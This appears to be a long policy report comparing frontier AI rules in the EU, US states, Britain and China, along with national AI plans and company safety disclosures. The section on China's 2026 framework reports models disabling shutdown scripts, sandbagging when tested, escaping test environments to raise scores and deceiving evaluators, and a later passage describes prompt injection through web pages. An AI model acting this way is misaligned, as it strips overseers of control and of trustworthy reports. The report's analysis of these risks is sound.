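There are real arguments for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument about small businesses is weak for the frontier laws, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The argument about definitions is stronger, though the three laws are so similar that a large company could probably meet all of them by following the strictest. On the same panel, Fiefia said that catastrophic risks crossing state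 lines were the federal government's responsibility, but he objected to freezing state laws before Congress had dealt with those risks, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 election manifesto for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government still has no frontier AI bill.

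This makes Britain hard to place on a single scale. It probably has the best government testing body of any country discussed here, yet Illinois can demand more from a frontier developer than the British government can. Britain had never imposed binding duties on frontier developers, so it didn't abandon any after the Paris summit.

### Whether disclosure makes models safer

Critics can fairly object that the state laws mostly require companies to publish documents. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that gives novices "decisive" help in making a pathogen. If tests show that a new model gives them substantial help, the company could judge that this is not decisive, publish the result and release the model. It may well have complied with California's law, even though the model is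 dangerous. An Illinois audit might not prevent this either, since the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, not whether the model is safe.

The fines are also small. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest Illinois penalty for one violation is $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

Defenders of these laws can reply that a published framework is legally binding, because SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and comply with" it. Before the law, a company could abandon a safety promise when a competitor got ahead, and nobody could take it to court. It can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers also give officials information that companies would rather keep quiet and that lawmakers need to write stricter rules later.

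The reply shows that disclosure has some value, but not that it is enough. None of the three state laws relies on a regulator approving models before release. After the midterms, a group of business leaders called for the federal government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would go well beyond the state laws. The EU's Act comes closer, because it requires developers to reduce the risks they find and lets the Commission restrict a model. The objection therefore applies much more to the California, New York and Illinois laws than to the EU's.

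How strict these laws are will depend on decisions that regulators and courts have yet to make. The Commission could reject a company's risk assessment as inadequate or accept whatever it receives. A state attorney general could treat a vague framework as a violation or decide that a weak case against a rich company isn't worth the cost. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, and Illinois's first audits come a year later. Congress could replace all three state laws before those audits begin.

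## Chinese AI law and technical standards

China's binding AI rules apply to companies based on the services they offer to the public, while the frontier laws in Europe and the three US states apply to developers based on the models they have trained. Chinese officials have written at length about loss of control and other frontier risks, but nearly all of that is in guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

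### What the binding rules cover

The central rules are the interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is their main enforcer. A company may need a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before launching a service in mainland China, as Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. After launch, it has to police the content its service produces, protect users and label AI-generated material. A laboratory that builds a model and uses it only internally has no duties under the measures.

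This scope suits a government that worries mainly about what people read. It also gives officials a specific company to hold responsible and a chance to set conditions just before launch.

The measures also cover training. Companies must use lawfully obtained data and give clear instructions to the people who label it, and inspectors can examine both the data and the algorithms. But inspectors are mainly concerned with content. In 2023, TC260 published a standard on how to build a "clean" training dataset, meaning one without politically sensitive material, according to China Media Project (2024). Officials could use the same powers to keep a model free of instructions for making pathogens, but the measures don't require them to.

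| Binding rule | In force | Content and users | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interim measures on generative AI services** | August 2023 | Security assessment and filing before many public launches; lawful training data; no banned political content | No required test for help with weapons or for loss of control |
| **Labelling measures** | September 2025 | Visible labels on AI-generated content, and hidden ones in the file data | None |
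| **Amended Cybersecurity Law** | January 2026 | General support for AI research, ethics and risk monitoring | No specific duty |
| **Interim measures on human-like AI interaction services** | July 2026 | Protection of people who use AI companions | None in the published draft |

The three later rules add little on frontier safety. Labels can help people recognise a deepfake, but they don't make instructions for a nerve agent any less dangerous. The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI for the first time, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* calls the change mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. According to the newsletter, it is part of a wider strategy of adding passages on AI to existing laws rather than passing a separate AI law.

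The measures on human-like AI took effect in the same week as Xi's speech in Shanghai, according to a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre on industrial cybersecurity. The CAC's December 2025 draft dealt with children, users at risk of suicide, and emotional dependence on chatbots. These are serious harms that few Western governments have regulated, but they are not frontier risks.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as having grown cautious since 2023. The agency has not rushed to issue more binding law, and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

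### Three editions of the framework

TC260 has released an edition of the framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment say the framework could preview future standards and possibly regulations.

Some of these risks had appeared in an earlier TC260 document, from February 2024, which suggested that companies pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to misuse for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It contained no concrete tests for these risks, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the American research organisation FAR.AI.

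The 2024 edition already covered weapons and loss of control. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It was more speculative about loss of control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Tribune, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This edition came out two months before Trump's election, so it can't have been a response to the American retreat from safety.

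The 2025 edition sharpened both warnings. TC260 now described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in an AI system's intelligence before it starts to gather resources and power. It added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked to threats to human survival. TC260 also pointed out that training data contains basic weapons science, which extremists could piece together using a model with good search abilities. The new edition introduced principles for grading risks as well, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

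**The 2026 edition** treats some of these dangers as things that have already happened. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a new passage on models that behave in unexpected ways covers those that get around safeguards, deceive the people evaluating them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside it cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- a model disabled a shutdown script so that it could continue its task
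- a model noticed that it was in a test and performed worse on purpose to get a more favourable result
- a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to raise its score.

The last of these closely resembles what OpenAI's agents had done in July 2026. A second box covers agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative to complete a legitimate task.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process escape their control. This goes further than the previous year's "leap", which was a scenario about the future.

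The weapons warning has changed less. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, finds that the 2026 edition includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, and that its main structural change is to treat agents and robots separately. The Chinese government's arms control white paper, however, flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but not other ways AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI. The regulator may now be paying more attention to biology, since it flagged risks where AI and biology meet, according to the headline of a September 2026 Concordia AI brief.

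The framework is still very broad. OhmyNews lists ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and limits on carbon emissions among the framework's subjects. TC260 also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The committee names innovation as the first priority in the same paragraph where it calls for common rules on catastrophic risk. A Chinese official could therefore cite the framework to support stricter testing, faster deployment or a complaint about the US government.

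TC260 does, however, acknowledge that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models and that no one can repair every copy. It balances this by criticizing closed models for having opaque rules that are hard for outsiders to audit. Neither the 2025 Action Plan nor Xi's speech discussed the problem with open-weight models so directly.

### What the framework asks of developers

Zhao notes that under the 2026 edition, developers should check safety during training as well as before launch. Companies should also build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in the same report that testing should combine a company's own assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. His academy helped write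 the framework, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The most detailed recommendations are about agents. An appendix recommends that companies give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is retired. OhmyNews compares this to how a company manages employees. The appendix takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, while the guidelines for model developers take up about two.

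TC260 grades an AI system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. European and American lawmakers rely mainly on computing power. A computing threshold might miss a cheap model that millions of people use in hospitals, so the Chinese method makes sense for that case. It is less suited to a very capable model that nobody outside the laboratory has used yet, because such a model would score low on two of the three measures.

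The people behind the framework admit that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's centre for data and technology, said in the same radio report that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. These checks are more basic than measuring whether a model can help make a pathogen.

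TC260 may fill some of the gaps. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who asked the members to anticipate frontier risks. But TC260's six priorities for the year, listed in Concordia AI's newsletter, were mostly about more immediate problems, such as personal data, human-like chatbots and the grading of applications. Agent safety was the only priority closely related to loss of control.

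### Agents and the unfinished general law

Chinese policy on AI agents changed quickly in 2026, partly because an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China early in the year. Several agencies warned the public about it. The industry ministry flagged security weaknesses in February. In March, the national cybersecurity response team described how attackers could hide instructions in a web page to trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on one social network. Most of these warnings were about ordinary hacking and careless use.

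In May, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that went further, naming "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Reuters reports that it requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents, and to recover from it. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. The policy has more authority than a TC260 framework because three powerful agencies issued it, but its requirements to improve can't be enforced without a measurable standard.

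In July, China's standards authority approved work on that standard, a mandatory national one called "Basic safety requirements for agent applications", according to the same industrial cybersecurity centre's digest. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 has published a practice guide on deploying agents and a draft of another on developing them, but both are voluntary.

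A general AI law is further off. Concordia AI wrote in spring 2026 that it was unclear whether or when one would appear. On 31 July a spokesman for the planning agency said the government would speed up work on one. A few weeks later Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, more cautiously told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, according to a longer version of the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

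Two groups of legal scholars are trying to shape Chinese AI law. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes that could follow from loss of control or cascading failures. The other, at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls for standards on frontier safety and clear responsibility for extreme risks. If legislators adopted either proposal, China would have binding duties on frontier AI safety for the first time. Legislators are not obliged to adopt either, and scholars have published similar drafts since at least 2024.

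### One model in three places

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. Some of its staff suspect the model could guide a biology graduate through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The company wants to launch it as a public chatbot in the EU, California and China on the same day.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
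| **Must it test for catastrophic risk before release?** | Yes. It must evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. | Partly. It must publish its own method of assessing catastrophic risk and follow it. | No. The security assessment mainly covers content, data and users. |
| **Who sees the result?** | The EU's AI Office | The public, in summary; the state emergency office, for risks from internal use | The regulator sees the assessment and filing, which need not include a test for catastrophic risk. |
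| **What must it report after an incident?** | Serious incidents, to the authorities | Critical safety incidents, to the state within 15 days | Illegal content and cybersecurity incidents; no separate duty for loss of control |
| **Who can stop the release?** | The Commission can restrict the model, but the company needs no approval first. | No state agency can block it in advance; the attorney general can seek fines. | The regulator can withhold approval of the public service. |

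In the EU, the company has to investigate its staff's suspicion because the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice covers biological weapons. Companies that don't sign the chapter have the same underlying duties. In California, the company has to apply whatever threshold it set in its own safety framework and publish a summary. Much of the paperwork would overlap. METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template for such a framework that marks which parts come from the EU Code and which from California's law.

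In China, the company must show that the chatbot handles forbidden subjects properly. These might include some questions about pathogens, which the chatbot might refuse to answer. But the company is not required to find out whether a patient user could get the same information by rephrasing the questions or splitting them into harmless-looking pieces. The company could receive approval even though no one had tested for the danger its staff suspected.

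But if Chinese regulators heard about the danger in some other way, they could stop the launch more easily than officials in Brussels or Sacramento. They have shown a willingness to hold products back. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. Those rules focused on content, so the delays show that the regulator can stop a release, but not that it would do so over a biological risk.

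The comparison changes if the company publishes the model's weights instead of running a chatbot. EU law applies to open-weight models with systemic risk, and California's law covers making a frontier model available for others to modify. In China, Zhao says, releasing the weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A company that also runs a chatbot on the model, as large Chinese developers often do, still has to file for the chatbot, but the weights may already be public by then.

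Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, and they proposed a permanent centre to do both. They don't think open models urgently need regulation today, but they warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump.

If a company uses a model only internally, for example to write code for the model's successor, California's reporting duty still applies, but China's 2023 measures do not. Whether the EU's rules apply is disputed.

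### Whether China regulates more or less

Madeline Carr, a political scientist at University College London, argues that China has regulated AI earlier and more widely than Western countries. China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on deepfakes in January 2023 and on generative AI that August, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Its rules also cover ordinary chatbots and AI companions that no American frontier law covers. If AI safety means protecting the public from AI products, one could reasonably conclude that China does more of it than the United States.

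Zhao and others point out that no outside evaluator in China has a right to continuing access while a company trains a model, and that companies have no general duty to test for catastrophic misuse.

The first point still holds under the 2026 framework. Li Yangchun's third-party checks and spot checks could bring in outsiders at several stages, but the framework gives nobody a legal right to enter a laboratory. This is a weak criticism of China in particular, because neither the AI Act nor California's law gives an outside evaluator a permanent place inside a company during training. The best-known plan to do so, from Anthropic's chief executive, is only a proposal.

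The second point is also correct, and it matters more. TC260 asks developers to assess many frontier risks, but a company that skips the biological tests breaks no specific rule. China is behind the EU here and somewhat behind California, but not behind the US federal government.

The mandatory agent standard is the most likely way for frontier risk to enter binding Chinese rules soon. Its effect will depend on whether the drafters require only permissions, records and human approval for agents in use, or also require developers to test the underlying model for deception and escape. The word "applications" in the standard's title suggests the narrower requirements.

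## National plans: China's AI Plus and the US AI Action Plan

China set a target for how widely people should use AI agents almost a year before its standards authority approved work on a safety standard for those agents. The target is part of AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. Officials learn from national plans like this one what to work on and what their superiors will measure. Such plans are better evidence of priorities than a speech to foreigners, although officials can also neglect a plan.

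### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its opinions on AI Plus on 26 August 2025. They cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. The suggestions include AI for crop breeding, virtual teachers and AI companions.

The best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, internet-connected cars, robots and wearables. But the State Council didn't explain what the percentages are a share of. If eight in ten new phones had AI features in 2027 but only one factory in four used an agent, whether China met the target would depend on which of the two officials counted. Mondaq's *China Issues Milestone Statement On AI Policy And Objectives* (2025) wrongly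 describes the target as AI integration across 70% of the six sectors.

By the end of 2025, more than 30% of manufacturers in China with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had deployed AI, according to state media figures in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. This official figure counts companies, so it can't show how close China is to 70% for devices and agents. It also doesn't measure how much each company uses AI. A factory with one camera that spots scratches might count the same as one that plans all its production with AI.

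The evidence is firmer for single products. Robotaxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American regulators have allowed commercial services in only six, as the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a set of expert comments. Chinese cities began testing driverless cars long before AI Plus, so the programme can't be the only cause of this lead.

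The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, and other agencies turn it into plans for their own fields. The education ministry published its *“AI + Education” Action Plan* in April 2026. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration wrote *Implementation Opinions* (2025) for the energy sector. The manufacturing plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, promises to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and develop two or three companies with global influence.

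The AI Plus opinions contain no rule about how to reward local officials, only a request that local governments adapt the programme to their own conditions and copy what works elsewhere. But local officials in China have often pursued technology targets energetically. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China recalls in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets and national performance indicators, often without checking for enough electricity or demand. AI Plus includes numerical targets for devices and agents but none for safety.

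Safety is the last of the 14 numbered items in China's AI Plus plan and takes up about 100 of the roughly 3,000 words in the English translation. The State Council names three problems: models whose workings nobody can inspect, false statements that models present as fact, and algorithmic bias. It asks for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

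The Action Plan that China had presented to the world in Shanghai a month earlier devoted about 10% of its words to safety. The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a programme for farms, schools and hospitals has more to cover than a text on global governance.

### The Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, extends AI Plus to 2030. A commentary in Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The subject had nevertheless grown a great deal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the plan from 2021. (Concordia AI counted 30 in the new plan, so the two probably counted different terms.)

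Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one focuses mostly on using it productively. The government wants to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", according to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

The plan also covers safety in more detail than its predecessor. The government promises to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, to strengthen security assessments and the registration of algorithms, and to build a framework for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI found that this wording closely follows remarks Xi made to the Politburo in April 2025, but the only concrete dangers it could find in the plan were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

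Concordia considers the general wording sensible for a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but the drafters were specific about technology. They named agents, multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text) and swarm intelligence, any of which could look dated by 2030.

Other documents from the same week in March contain a similar mixture. Premier Li Qiang's annual report called for better AI governance, the first time such language had appeared there, and for faster adoption of AI agents. The NDRC promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing AI safety risks. That promise matters because the NDRC also coordinates AI Plus, so it is responsible for both.

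Zhang also points to "trigger-based regulation" in the Five-Year Plan, under which regulators let a new technology develop and intervene quickly when concrete risks appear. She argues that this permissive approach was central to the early growth of China's internet economy and that the government now applies it to generative AI. The approach suits deepfakes, which do their damage gradually and in public, but is much less suited to open-weight models that could help someone make a pathogen, because regulators cannot recall the copies after the first attack.

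### The guidelines of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), put AI risk in the headline, but the guidelines are much broader. Their 19 measures also cover mining, carbon markets and researchers' pay, and AI Plus is the tenth.

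That tenth measure combines the two aims. The leadership wants to "vigorously" promote AI in every industry, and to build systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response so that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The State Council had asked for the same three systems in August 2025, in almost the same words. The request now comes from the Central Committee, which outranks the State Council.

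VOA points out that China has yet to specify which agencies will run the monitoring and emergency systems. National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation”* (2026) explains that documents called "opinions", such as these guidelines, set priorities without the binding force of a law. The article covers a further set of opinions, from 21 October, which repeated the call for AI Plus.

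Other parts of the Chinese text, which Xinhua released, help to show how much weight the safety sentence carries. For drones, air taxis and commercial spaceflight, the leadership asks for development "on the premise of ensuring safety". AI gets no such condition. Measure 15 calls for stronger governance of AI and biotechnology, but in the same measure the leadership tells regulators to make fewer on-site inspections. (This applies to market regulation in general, so AI companies may not be the main beneficiaries.)

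The guidelines are tougher on wasted money and will hold officials accountable for major losses caused by blind investment. In an interview on the NDRC's website, which the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily relayed, an official said the guidelines' four principles were meant to correct problems such as blind investment and headlong rushes into new industries.

### The American and British plans

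The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, a few days before China's global action plan. The US plan opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and it promises to remove "bureaucratic red tape and onerous regulation". Yet it contains only three substantive references to China, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*.

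Chorzempa sees striking similarities between the American plan and the Chinese Five-Year Plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to a contest between states, want to develop and use it faster, and favour open models despite the risks. The Chinese drafters wrote about "fierce international competition" and, like the Americans, used military metaphors. He finds that the plans differ mainly in the role they give the state. Washington wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to organise computing power, data and domestic chips.

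Behind the race language, the American plan deals with frontier safety more directly than AI Plus does. Among other things, it recommends that:

- CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with CBRN weapons
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack
- researchers with federal funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

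The DNA rule would help even if every AI safeguard failed, because someone with a model's instructions for making a pathogen would still need the genetic material. The research programme is relevant to loss of control, though the plan presents it largely as a way to make AI dependable enough for defence. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer.

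| Plan | Main aim for AI | Dangers named | Most specific safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Plus**, August 2025 | Spread AI through six fields; 70% and 90% targets | Opaque models, false output, bias | Monitoring, warning and emergency systems |
| **15th Five-Year Plan**, March 2026 | Use AI productively; rely less on foreign technology | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | Risk management over a system's whole life |
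| **October 2026 guidelines** | Carry out AI Plus in full | None in the AI measure | The same three systems as in AI Plus |
| **US AI Action Plan**, July 2025 | Win the race through deregulation and infrastructure | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, unpredictable models | Tests of frontier models; screening of DNA orders |

On this evidence the two countries did not trade places. The US AI Action Plan has the most aggressive language about winning of the four plans, and it is also the only one that names biological weapons. China warned about such weapons in TC260's framework, which has much less authority than a Five-Year Plan. But the American provisions are only recommendations to agencies, and the first depends on a testing centre that spent much of 2026 without a permanent director.

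Britain published its own growth plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote it for the government, which broadly accepted its 50 recommendations. They include special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing power for research by 2030. Clifford also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding its AI Safety Institute. The institute changed its name in February, but its budget grew, so Britain increased funding for AI testing while pursuing growth.

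### What can be said about money

Spending would be a good check on these plans, but the available figures are hard to compare. The AI Plus opinions contain no budget, and much of the support for deployment reaches companies through banks, state purchasing and cheap electricity. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Charles Sun of Yale adds that the finance ministry proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when government buyers compare bids. Some data centres that install Chinese AI chips have reportedly cut their power costs by up to half.

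The British and American institutes have budgets for safety work, while CnAISDA appears to have none. These figures show that China has several financial tools for spreading AI, but they can't be used to calculate the ratio of safety spending to deployment spending in any of the three countries. Companies have to repay the loans, most of which have nothing to do with AI, and the institutes' budgets leave out safety research that governments fund at universities.

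### When the two aims conflict

Chinese officials describe their policy as "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). In the EUCLERA translation, the government promises to "consolidate security in the course of development and pursue development in a secure environment". The NDRC official who explained the October guidelines said development and security should reinforce each other.

The word for security here is again *anquan*, which includes food supply, finance and dependence on foreign technology. A factory that makes Chinese AI chips therefore counts as progress on both development and security. Officials can follow the formula for a long time without having to choose between the two. But the formula contains no rule for when they conflict, as with a model that would raise productivity and also help people make weapons. Whether AI Plus puts development first depends on how officials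 decide such cases.

Employment is the clearest case in which the State Council has been willing to slow its own AI programme. In late October 2026 its General Office published 18 tasks to protect jobs, which Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) summarises. Officials should be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries and consider how widely and quickly to introduce it. Some AI projects would need an assessment of their effect on jobs. The government also encourages companies to set an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers and help them retrain, as Rai reports in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026). Much of this is encouraged rather than required.

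China has also put political control before fast growth. In 2023, its regulators kept chatbots off the market for months while they finished their rules on content. The October warnings about blind investment are a third case, in which China put financial prudence first.

None of these cases involves frontier safety, though the spread of AI agents comes closest. Li Qiang asked for faster adoption of agents in March 2026, while official bodies were warning the public about OpenClaw. Work on the mandatory safety standard began four months later. The 2027 target stayed in place with no condition that the standard be ready first, so the timetable puts development first, with safety expected to follow.

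Open-weight models are another case. In AI Plus, the State Council supports open-source communities and suggests that students earn course credit for contributing to them. The plan makes no exception for models that might be too dangerous to release. TC260 has since acknowledged the problem, but the October guidelines left the policy unchanged. Development has so far taken priority in both cases, but the evidence is thin because neither involved a known test result showing that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

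Washington has not always put security first either. The American plan calls for stronger export controls to keep advanced chips from rivals, but shortly before the plan came out, the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, this was part of a trade deal in which China eased its own restrictions on rare earths.

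### Spreading AI and building the most capable model

Heads of American AI companies often say they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Chinese plans are mostly about using existing AI. The Five-Year Plan does mention "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes in the DigiChina collection that the Chinese term can simply mean "general-purpose". The government's one-year plan for 2026 did not mention general AI.

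The two aims carry different risks. A hospital in Chengdu that uses a two-year-old model to summarise patient records may make mistakes or leak data, but it gives nobody a new way to build a weapon. A laboratory that trains a far more capable model might create such a danger even before releasing it. A government can therefore push AI Plus very hard without adding much to the most severe risks, so calling China's agenda "development first" does not settle how dangerous it is.

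This offers only limited reassurance, for several reasons. AI Plus aims to spread the use of agents, and a malfunctioning agent that runs payments or power equipment can do more harm than a malfunctioning chatbot. The Five-Year Plan also provides for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, which would be useful for training frontier models. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI.

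China's modest ambitions may also owe more to a shortage of chips than to caution. Schaefer thinks American export controls are pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has. A government that cannot buy enough chips to lead has good reason to emphasise practical uses, whether or not it thinks leading is dangerous.

Following a few months behind offers limited protection. In the British institute's tests of hacking skills, the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. Chinese developers and regulators can use those months to learn from American mistakes, but the same capabilities still appear in models that anyone can download.

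## What developers publish and what independent tests of their models find

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve AI companies published or updated a plan for managing severe risks in 2025. That same year, US Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to discuss safety, so American companies did not simply follow their government's language. Chinese companies didn't follow theirs either, at least until the second half of 2026. Chinese officials asked for AI that stays under human control, but leading developers published very little about whether their models could escape that control.

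### What companies promised

In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets its own capability thresholds and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if a model crosses one. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the limits they had set. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), based in Beijing, was the only mainland Chinese company among these first signatories.

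METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 published frameworks. Nine come from American companies (counting Google DeepMind) and the other three from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Z.ai is not on the list, but neither are Mistral, IBM and Samsung, which also signed in Seoul.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate pledge organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to have safety teams, red-team their models and be more transparent. The pledge does not include the central promise made in Seoul to hold back a model that crosses a threshold.

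The most detailed Chinese framework, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in 2025, covers seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models that copy themselves. Each danger has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks a risk that nobody should accept. A developer can release a model that stays below both lines and monitor it routinely. Above the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and restrict the release, and above the red line it should stop.

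In the study that Jack Clark wrote about, the laboratory tested recent models against these lines, and none crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, added ways to reduce the risks. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute, and its framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a similar commitment to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

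Anthropic's new policy no longer requires a pause when a competitor is close behind, which is when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. A company in Anthropic's position can argue that pausing alone achieves little, because a less careful competitor would build the same model a few months later. Anthropic made the change while the federal government was attacking regulation, but competition would explain it just as well.

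Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that other companies had weakened their promises too. The article covers the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. No company scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The industry's weakest category was "existential safety", which includes plans to prevent loss of control.

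The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so its reviewers may be strict. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The four that did not were Alibaba and DeepSeek of China, xAI of the United States and Mistral of France.

### What companies disclose about their tests

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A week later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, its flagship at the time. The two companies disclosed very different amounts about these models.

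Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Because the company published that judgement, readers can dispute it. Anthropic had also reported hacking tests for earlier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Anthropic's results on two named benchmarks and on 23 private challenges written with a security company. But Anthropic had not set a formal threshold for hacking, so outsiders couldn't tell which result would have led it to hold a model back.

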